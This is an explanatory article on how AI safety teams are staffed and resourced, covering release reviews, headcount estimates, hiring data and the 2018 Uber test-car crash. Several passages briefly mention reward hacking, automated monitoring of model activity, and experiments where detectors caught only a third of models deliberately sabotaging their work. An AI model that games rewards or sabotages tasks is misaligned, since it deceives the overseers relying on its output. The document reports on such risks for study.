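# Staffing, Expertise and Resources in AI Safety Teams

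## What AI safety teams do and what they need

An AI safety team works mainly to find, reduce or monitor harms from an AI system, rather than to make the system more capable or sell it. Companies that build frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) employ such teams to study how models behave, test them before release, build protections against misuse and respond when something goes wrong. Some governments and non-profits run similar teams. Many of these are external evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety claims.

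Companies may give AI safety work to one team with its own head (dedicated staffing), share it among people in several other teams (distributed staffing), or use an arrangement in between. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team that study emerging risks, and a Safeguards team that tests the company's usage rules with outside specialists, according to its *Voluntary commitments*.

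### The kinds of safety work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend and stay responsive to human oversight. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's researchers improve the reward models that score behaviour during training, train models to be honest about their actions and limits, and try to reduce reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. This work requires research training in machine learning and the engineering skill to run experiments on very large models.

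Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before a company offers it to users. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, every covered model goes through automated tests. Where reviewers want more evidence, the company also runs "deep dives", which may involve human experts. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and techniques may later reveal more.

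A tester therefore needs knowledge of the relevant field, such as biology or computer security, and skill in threat modelling, which means working out who could turn an ability into harm and by what steps. OpenAI asked a lot of one person when it advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025. The duties included building threat models, running evaluations and setting risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The post also required deep expertise in machine learning and the ability to explain risk trade-offs to other teams, according to CiOL's *OpenAI seeks head of preparedness as AI risks move center stage*.

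Safeguards are technical and human measures, such as filters, refusals and account bans, that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour of a model. Part of this work comes from trust and safety, the branch of an online platform that writes and enforces its rules on abuse and illegal content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. While testing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the staff found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before the launch, they built new detection methods and an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse. They needed a mix of skills to anticipate the spam, measure it and write the software in time.

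Monitoring and incident response continue for as long as a model runs. In August 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that starts with detectors, which inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Other warnings come from employees, users, regulators and the press, and staff must sort them by severity, then find and fix the cause. This work suits security engineers, data analysts and investigators, and experience of how abusers behave is useful.

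Release reviews combine the results of the other work. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy stating which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then recommends release, further tests or stronger protections. Reviewers need broad enough technical knowledge to tell strong results from weak ones, and they need to be independent enough to report their judgment.

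### People, skill, compute, time and authority

A safety team can have a resourcing gap, meaning too few people or too little money, computing power or time for a process to work as designed. It can also have an expertise gap, where it has enough people but they lack the knowledge or training for the task.

Monitoring is the clearest example of the need for people. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time staff working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or illness. Paging people at home takes fewer staff, but responses are somewhat slower and those on call lose some sleep.

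A large safety team can still lack the expertise it needs. Ten machine learning engineers may run a biology test perfectly and still be unable to judge whether the model's answer would work in a laboratory. Companies can get some of this expertise from outside, as Anthropic's Safeguards staff do when they consult experts on terrorism, child safety and mental health, but someone inside the company has to recognise when a question needs an expert.

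Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, limits safety work even where teams have plenty of staff. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covered, though this varied widely between workloads. Companies short of compute therefore have a motive to monitor less.

Safety teams need time, and management decides whether they get it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the research environments and widened monitoring. It also held back its largest planned run. The company acknowledged great cost and delay to its research. Hiring more people would not have given the existing staff those two weeks.

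A safety team's authority, meaning its power to delay or stop a release, should be assessed separately from its staffing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may do so without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. If OpenAI doubled the number of its testers, the group would read fuller reports, but the same people would make the decision.

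At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release, under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The officer also oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" to the policy. A board can also hold formal powers. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes the safety committee of OpenAI's board as supposedly having an effective right of approval, including the power to halt releases. How such a right works in practice depends on what information the committee receives and whether its members are willing to exercise the right.

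Shortages of authority and shortages of staff need different remedies. Recruitment does not help a well-staffed team that executives overrule, while an officer who holds a veto but has no testers lacks the test results to justify using it. The two shortages can still share a cause, since at OpenAI the people who decide on a release also decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "challenging to appropriately prioritize and resource" because it may conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

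### How a shortage weakens a process

Trouble usually begins when requests for review arrive faster than people can finish them. This can happen even if nobody leaves, if the amount of work per model grows. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which requires people to write the documents and other people to check them.

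If managers have fixed a release date, a team that falls behind has to cut something, and the easiest work to cut is whatever the rules leave to discretion. OpenAI's framework requires automated tests for covered models. The advisory group judges whether to do deep dives, and independent outside testing depends on whether the company thinks it is warranted, "available and feasible". A hurried team could therefore drop the expert work and still follow the procedure.

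A few people also hold much of a small team's knowledge. One engineer may be the only person who knows why a test uses a particular threshold, or which filter fails when another team updates the product. When that engineer leaves, the written process remains but no longer does everything it was meant to do. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this problem. Members of the advisory group serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them to preserve continuity of knowledge.

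Staff need a way to get warnings to someone who can act on them. If a manager leaves and is not replaced, reports may go to an unmonitored inbox or to a colleague with no power over the product. Anthropic's policy provides several routes for reports that the company has broken its own rules, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer and, if the complaint concerns that officer, a member of the board. Such routes can work. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a release after its own researchers raised concerns.

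Gaps in expertise are hardest to notice when nobody on the team knows how to look for a risk, because no failed test or growing backlog reveals them. OpenAI acknowledges two such areas. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Hiring more of the same kind of staff would do little for the nuclear work, because it requires people with security clearances and access to secret information, which a company cannot obtain through recruitment alone.

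### An illustration: the review queue

A hypothetical example shows how abruptly a busy team can fall behind. Suppose a team receives an average of λ review requests a month and handles them one at a time, in the order they arrive. It could finish an average of μ reviews a month if it always had work. The times between requests and the lengths of reviews vary randomly, both following exponential distributions. As long as μ is greater than λ, the average time from request to finished review is 1/(μ − λ) months.

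For a team with a capacity of 10 reviews a month, the formula gives these results:

| Requests per month | Average time to a finished review | Average number of reviews waiting or in progress | Share unfinished one month after the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | half a month | 4 | 14% |
| 9 | 1 month | 9 | 37% |
| 9.5 | 2 months | 19 | 61% |

In every row, the work averages a tenth of a month, or about three days, and the rest of the time is waiting. Requests wait because they bunch together by chance, and a team cannot save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. Losing staff lengthens delays just as additional requests do. If 8 requests arrive each month and departures cut capacity from 10 to 9, the average time to complete a request doubles from half a month to a month. At a capacity of 8, the backlog grows without limit.

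If the company sets each release date one month after the request, about one review in seven misses the date at 8 requests a month, and three in five miss it at 9.5. Managers can move the date, release the model with the review unfinished, or shorten the reviews. At 9.5 requests a month, shortening the average review by 13% raises capacity to 11.5 and reduces the average turnaround from two months to half a month. This calculation doesn't account for any problems that the shorter reviews would miss.

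Unlike the model, real teams have more than one reviewer, let urgent cases jump the line, and receive requests in clusters around planned launches. Their bottleneck may be compute, in which case another reviewer would not help. The figures are also long-run averages, which a queue this close to capacity would take years to reach. Delays on real teams still rise steeply near full capacity, but the model's specific figures do not apply to them.

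### What would show that a staffing gap caused a failure

An understaffed safety team may not be the cause of a harmful release, even if both occur in the same month. To show that it was, an investigator would need to establish what the process required, that the team fell short of it before the failure, that the missing work would probably have caught the hazard, and that somebody would then have acted on the finding. If no known test could have detected the problem, the cause was a technical limit. If executives had the warning and released the product anyway, the cause was a leadership decision. If the person with the warning had no power to stop the release, the cause was a lack of authority.

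A second kind of evidence comes from comparing many cases, as in drug regulation. In 1992 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) money for staff from company fees and tied this funding to review deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines were introduced. Among 337 drugs from the deadline era, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 6.92 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, a prominent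 safety notice on the label.

The study is strong because it used a rule change with a known date, hundreds of comparable decisions, common measures of harm, and controls for the disease, the drug's novelty and the firm's experience. Records of advisory meetings also suggested a mechanism, in which deliberation and communication about risks suffered as the deadline approached. The harm came from a shortage of time, although the agency's drug centre had grown from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005.

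Even so, the evidence is observational, and the FDA contested an earlier version of it in 2008. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency replied that its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among such drugs, but too few to be statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it. In KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Carpenter accepted that nobody could point to a single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference.

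Public evidence about AI companies mostly consists of such single cases. Major failures are few and unlike one another, and staff cuts tend to coincide with new managers, products or priorities, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Reporters also cover failures more than uneventful releases by equally small teams. The records that could settle a case, such as review logs, staffing plans and the warnings people sent, usually stay inside the company. Even Anthropic, which commits to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, publishes them with redactions. Outsiders can seldom establish what a larger or slower team would have found, even though they can often establish that a team was small or hurried.

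## How many people work on AI safety

Outside estimates of safety staff at the largest AI companies range from about a hundred people to nearly four hundred, depending mostly on which jobs count as safety work. The wider field, which also includes universities, non-profits and government bodies, probably employed more than a thousand people in 2025. All these figures come from public sources such as staff pages, job advertisements and published research, each of which misses some of the work.

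### Counting people

Olson (2026) looked at how the leading AI companies divide their staff in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. She concluded that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, her totals were roughly 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 staff (3.4%) at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI (which makes the Grok chatbot).

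The division is correct, but the inputs are hard to check. Olson called the result "a rough estimate", and according to Mentat, the counting method is undisclosed and the term "safety role" is undefined. A reader can't tell whether the 373 include, for example, an analyst who bans accounts for fraud. Counting only full-time safety staff also leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work.

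Team sizes also vary widely around the average. Mentat cites about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If Olson's total includes those people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had around 170 between them.

Even the total number of employees at Anthropic and OpenAI can only be estimated, because the companies report it sporadically, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. An earlier column by Olson, quoted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), put Anthropic's staff at roughly 2,000. A month later, the Intelligibberish blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) gave approximately 1,500. A hypothetical safety team of 100 would be 5% of Anthropic's staff by the first figure and 6.7% by the second.

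*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, counting two half-time staff as one FTE. Technical research grew from 300 to 600 FTEs, and other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500.

McAleese built the 2025 figures from two lists of organisations. For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he relied on research agendas and publications, and included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He added 10 governance staff each for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, for a total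 of 105 people across the three companies.

Olson's total for the same three companies is about 370, if xAI contributed only two or three people. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counts 25 people and the figure cited a few months later is about 200. Hiring could hardly explain an eightfold difference in that time. The two counts must cover different groups of people, or one must be badly wrong.

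Several readers told McAleese that his company figures looked too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese conceded that he might be underestimating teams that had grown quickly, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

Another reader argued more generally that if each new edition of the estimates adds people who were already in the field, the latest one is probably missing people too. McAleese's 2022 figures implied fewer than 50 technical safety researchers in 2016, while the 2025 version implied more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested an undercount of 50 to 100%, which would put the technical total for 2025 at 900 to 1,200.

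McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed an assumption. The old model started each organisation at one FTE and grew it steadily, while the new one uses the organisation's present size for every year since its founding. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which McAleese agreed was probably too high. So some of the upward revision is an artefact of the model. But the added organisations are the kind the reader thought had been left out, so an undercount remains likely, though its size is a guess.

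The same assumption overstates staff numbers in the early years, so technical staff probably grew faster than the 21% a year that McAleese's model gives. For non-technical staff, comparing his 2022 and 2025 figures overstates growth. He estimated 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022 and listed 489 in 2025, but organisations founded by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 489 at their present size. Much of the apparent fivefold growth could therefore come from a wider search.

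### Counting job advertisements

Companies seldom publish staff lists, but they do advertise vacancies. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts by job type the open roles that Epoch AI collected from company careers pages in early March. Sales and related jobs made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

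The analysis has no separate category for safety, so it doesn't give the safety share of openings. The research figures can't be used as an estimate or even an upper limit, because some safety jobs may be counted elsewhere. Alignment researchers would probably fall under research, but engineers who build filters and analysts who enforce usage rules could fall under engineering, policy or operations. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, with roughly 50 in research and 200 in sales.

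*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis, used an AI coding tool to sort job advertisements from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found the most safety openings at Anthropic. Its safety category covers AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, but it counts alignment and interpretability as research. The safety category would therefore include an engineer who protects the company's own network but not a researcher who studies whether models deceive their users.

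The newsletter also concluded that OpenAI's alignment team was not hiring publicly. However, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which draws on an archive of job advertisements, lists an OpenAI vacancy for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years by August 2026. Either the sorting missed this vacancy or the advertisement was temporarily not visible.

That vacancy points to a more general problem, which is that snapshots overrepresent advertisements that stay up longer. The number open at any moment equals the rate at which a company posts them multiplied by the average time they stay up. If safety advertisements are 4% of those a company posts but stay up twice as long as the others, they will be nearly 8% of those open on a given day, and an observer will think the company is hiring safety staff at almost twice the real rate.

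The oldest of the 749 OpenAI job openings that FirstIn recorded on 21 August 2026 was for a researcher in robustness and safety training, and had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that long delays usually mean a high bar, poor pay or a lack of willing candidates. A company might also leave one advertisement up and hire several people through it. The advertisement alone therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI has struggled to fill the post or has hired several people for it.

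Denain and Hutcheson similarly warn that one listing may lead to one hire, ten or none. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), which collected 69 openings at eight AI safety organisations in June, notes that much senior hiring happens without a public advertisement. It keeps Anthropic's vacancies separate because most are not for safety work.

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* has newer data that could support a better count, in a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings updated to 25 November 2026. Applying one definition of safety to the whole archive would show whether safety roles were a rising or falling share of new postings, but not how many people the companies employed.

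InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (October 2026) cites LinkedIn figures showing that AI safety vacancies rose 91% in twelve months, while vacancies for specialists who install AI in customers' businesses rose 226%. The ratio of safety vacancies to installation vacancies therefore fell by about 41% (1.91 / 3.26 ≈ 0.59). LinkedIn's figures cover many employers, so they don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic divided their hiring.

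### Counting publications

Published research offers another way to estimate a company's priorities. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016, the Anthropic posts to 2021 and the DeepMind papers only to 2023. Finke gave the titles to a version of Gemini, Google's language model, which estimated how likely each one was to be about safety, capabilities or something else.

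Finke then rounded each publication's safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that a publication concerned safety changed over time. The safety share of publications was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It was falling at Anthropic, a trend Finke called "very robust". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it equal to OpenAI.

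The ranking of companies is less reliable than the trends because the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Rounding also discards information. For example, a title the model rated 45% safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would not count as safety, even though safety was the most likely label. And a title may not reveal that a paper on a topic such as training methods has a safety purpose.

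The most damaging objection to the Anthropic result is that Finke's program did not read the company's separate alignment site, the only place it publishes many of its safety posts. The omission lowers Anthropic's measured share, and could by itself produce a downward trend if more of the company's safety work moved to that site over the years. Finke accepted the point and said he would need to produce a second version.

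Another commenter noted that AI companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, but often publish safety work. This makes safety look like a larger part of research at all three companies than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes much science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications relative to the other two companies. The commenter thought public data could not answer the question, because what matters is safety's share of work on frontier models, and companies publish little of that work.

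Finke thought the method's main fault was that it treats every publication as equal, so a two-page post counts as much as a paper that took twenty people a year. He suggested weighting papers by their number of authors, which would bring the measure closer to staff time. The weighted count would still leave out most of the people who monitor models, answer abuse reports and maintain filters, since their work seldom leads to a paper.

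### Who counts as safety staff

A narrow definition includes people who research how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, and McAleese's company figures roughly follow it. A broad definition adds those who write usage rules, investigate abuse and build safeguards. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company was recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. The narrow definition would leave out these analysts, even though they work on some of the most serious risks.

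LinkedIn uses the term broadly. InternetUA's example vacancies include an Anthropic analyst who enforces child-safety rules, a data scientist on an OpenAI safety team and a strategist for Google's policies on children and families. These jobs would usually count as trust and safety.

Both definitions are valid, and which one to use depends on the question. Judging whether a company is preparing for systems far more capable than today's requires the narrow count, while judging whether it can handle a wave of fraud or sexualised images requires the broad one. If a critic cites the narrow number and the company replies with the broad one, both numbers can be accurate, so neither disproves the other.

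A few people reject both counts. One commenter on Finke's analysis argued that no company does safety work capable of preventing human extinction, so the teams might as well not exist. On that view, the correct number is zero regardless of the personnel data. Most of the dispute, however, concerns people whose jobs are only partly about safety.

Defenders of small dedicated teams argue, with some justification, that engineers throughout a company do safety work. The people who train a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to the same team that trains it to write code. McAleese considers the omission of part-time contributors a weakness of his own method.

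How much engineers add to the total depends on how much of their time they spend on safety. If 1,000 engineers each spend 5% of their time on it, they contribute 50 full-time equivalents. At 20%, they contribute 200, which would double the figure in circulation for OpenAI. Outsiders don't know which percentage is closer to the truth, and managers may not either unless staff record their time by task.

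Reorganisations can make safety staff still harder to count. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. If people in the merged group do both kinds of work, an organisation chart no longer separates safety work from research. The number of safety staff could appear to fall while the hours spent on safety stayed the same, or the hours could fall without any visible change in staff.

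The argument for distributed staffing supports claims about effort better than claims about independence. An engineer who has to finish both a product feature and a safety test before a launch reports to a manager who wants the launch to happen, whereas a dedicated tester at least has no feature to finish. Companies that rely on distributed staffing could let others check their claim by publishing how many FTEs they spend on specific safety tasks and how many of the people doing those tasks have no product duties.

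### Shares, growth and users

Critics often express staff counts as ratios. Mentat says close to a billion people use the four companies' models. If the number were one billion, there would be about 2.7 million users for each of Olson's 373 safety staff. Project Liberty's *The AI jobs crisis* reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, which would be 4.5 million for each of OpenAI's reported 200 safety staff.

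The table shows what happens to Olson's result if the count is wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

| Safety staff at the four companies | Safety share of 11,000 staff | Users per safety employee, at one billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 187 (about half the reported count) | 1.7% | 5.3 million |
| 373 (the reported count) | 3.4% | 2.7 million |
| 746 (twice the reported count) | 6.8% | 1.3 million |

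Safety staff are a small minority in every row, and an error of this size would not change that. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. If the reported safety share is 3% of staff at one company and 5% at another, missing half the safety staff at the first would put the two in the wrong order. The narrow and broad counts of OpenAI's safety staff differ by much more than a factor of two.

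Hiring can change the share of a company's staff who work on safety, even when nobody leaves. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI employed about 4,500 people in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, mainly by hiring in product development, engineering, research and sales. If 200 of the original 4,500 worked on safety, their share would be 4.4%. The share after the expansion would depend on how many of the 3,500 recruits worked on safety.

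| Safety staff among 3,500 recruits | Safety staff after growth | Safety share of 8,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 300 | 3.8% |
| 156 | 356 | 4.4% |
| 350 | 550 | 6.9% |

In the second row, OpenAI would have increased its safety staff by half, but their share of all staff would still have fallen. To keep the share constant, safety staff would have had to grow by 78%, the same rate as the whole company. A company's announcement of record safety hiring and a critic's report of a falling safety share can therefore both be true in the same year.

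Which of the two matters more depends on what the other recruits do. A thousand extra accountants would lower the safety share but add little to the safety team's work, whereas as many product engineers would probably launch more features, each of which might need a review. Sales staff fall in between, because they bring in customers who use the model in ways its testers may not have considered. Denain and Hutcheson found that 17% of OpenAI's openings were for technical staff who help customers adopt AI, up from 11% a year before.

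### Measuring the workload

The number of users is a poor guide to how many safety staff a company needs. A team that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons runs the same tests for ten million users as for a billion. A filter takes about as much work to design for a small audience as for a large one, though it costs more to run for the large one. Many users never ask for anything risky, and one skilled attacker can create more work than a million of them. User numbers are a better guide to staffing for work that grows in proportion to them, such as handling abuse reports and appeals against account bans.

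For pre-release testing, the number of models and features released is a better measure. Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026 alone, according to the Olson column quoted in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*. If each of 30 launches needed one person-week of safety review, the company would need seven full-time reviewers, assuming about 4.3 weeks in a month. At three person-weeks each, it would need 21, and more to avoid queues when several launches arrive together. Many small features would need no review, while a new frontier model could occupy dozens of people, so a useful count would weight each release by its risk.

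For monitoring, the number of AI agents matters more than the number of people who start them. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, often for hours and without supervision. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the upper bound of an Epoch AI estimate is nearly two billion agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models. Dividing that number by 373 would have the same fault as the user ratio, since most agents will do routine work and many will run on other companies' models. The hours agents run and the permissions they hold would better indicate how much monitoring is needed, because an agent that can change a company's payment system deserves closer attention than one that sorts photographs.

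Each additional language a product supports requires new test questions and reviewers, even if it brings few users. A filter that detects threats in English may miss them in Amharic or Tamil, and a team needs someone who understands the language well enough to notice. A company whose 200 safety staff can cover ten languages may be less prepared to launch in fifty than a company with a smaller safety team and better outside help.

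The number of incidents handled per employee comes closest to measuring the daily workload of response staff, but it also depends on how hard the team looks for incidents. It may rise because detection has improved, or fall because nobody is looking. The time from report to resolution and the number of unresolved serious cases are better signs of overload, provided that managers don't close cases early to improve the figures.

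Automation complicates all these measures, because software such as OpenAI's automated investigators can do work that reviewers would otherwise do. Consider a hypothetical monitoring system in which agents run a million sessions a day and detectors flag one in a thousand. If software resolves 95% of the 1,000 flagged cases, people must examine the other 50. Five reviewers can do this if each examines ten cases a day.

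If the number of sessions grows tenfold, the same system sends people 500 cases a day and needs 50 reviewers. The original five would still be enough if the software resolved 99.5% of cases. Automation can therefore hold staff numbers steady during rapid growth, but only if it improves about as fast as the workload rises. Reviewers also need time to check a sample of the cases the software closes. Intelligibberish cites experiments by Anthropic in which automated detection without human help caught only one in three models that were deliberately sabotaging their work. Better detectors may have raised that figure since then.

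The cases left for people are likely to be the hardest, so ten a day may be too many. Software also uses compute that isn't included in a staff count, such as the roughly 20% that monitoring adds at OpenAI. A company that replaced half its reviewers with automated investigators could lower the share of its staff working on safety while raising the share of its compute used for safety.

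## The 2018 Uber self-driving car crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was in the driver's seat as the safety operator, the employee who watches the road and takes over if the software fails. Herzberg was the first person to die in a crash involving an autonomous test vehicle, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

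The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings 20 months after the crash. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the car's data logs, video of the operator, her training record and interviews with staff. These records make it possible to check a staffing explanation against what happened second by second.

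### The last six seconds

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that developed the software, had fitted a Volvo XC90 with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car was travelling at about 44 mph on a route that ATG had mapped in advance.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives normally | Looks down towards the centre console |
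| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first static, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
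| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gradually | Turns the wheel at 0.02 seconds |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The software also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

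ATG added the one-second delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her to do so. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact.

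The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but ATG switched it off during automated driving. The Volvo's radar and ATG's radar used the same frequencies, and the Volvo's brakes could not rank commands from two systems.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. A simple calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact but kept ATG's limit on how quickly braking could increase, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. To avoid her, the car needed to recognise her earlier or brake much more sharply, or the operator had to step in.

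Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, according to the NTSB. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during her first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reported that Tempe police concluded the crash would not have happened if she had been watching the road.

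### Staffing, training and checks

When Vasquez joined ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. That autumn, ATG gave the driver a tablet for the notes and removed the second person. ATG told investigators that the tablet had simplified the task and that the change let it run more cars. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

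A shortage of operators was probably not the reason ATG made this change. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, part of the investigation's evidence file, lists 254 operators, 16 supervisors and 40 test cars in Tempe. Three of the site's ten shift teams were scheduled to work at the time of the crash. If the teams were equal in size, about 76 operators were scheduled, almost enough to put two in every car even if all 40 had been on the road. Absences and breaks would have lowered the number available, but ATG seems to have had enough operators and used them to run more cars.

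Operators received at least three weeks of training in classrooms, on a closed course and under supervision on public roads. They practised reacting to motorised dummies that moved into the road and learned to hold their hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Vasquez passed the tests and later received a bonus for her performance. By the night of the crash, she had spent 152 hours in cars operating in self-driving mode and had completed the Tempe route 73 times in that mode. ATG had thus trained its staff to expect people crossing mid-block, a hazard its software was not designed to anticipate.

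ATG banned operators from using hand-held phones, and posters near their lounge repeated the ban. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

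Removing the second operator also weakened this system of checks. ATG encouraged staff to report one another's violations, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to see her looking at a phone. Such reports were the main reason managers watched the video, and they became less likely when the need for review was greater.

The supervisors probably had time for more checks, but nobody had made them a routine duty. Watching five minutes of video of each operator every week would have taken the 16 supervisors 21 hours in total, or about 80 minutes each.

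One reason may be that operational safety was nobody's main job. ATG had grown from 40 employees to more than 1,000, yet it had no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also handled the safety manager's duties. According to the NTSB's operations report, ATG did have a technical team for system safety, so the gap was in how the company ran its tests, not in safety engineering as a whole. ATG also failed to enforce other policies. Its rules required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had affected her.

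### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aircraft crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Making a system more reliable can therefore make people worse at catching its failures.

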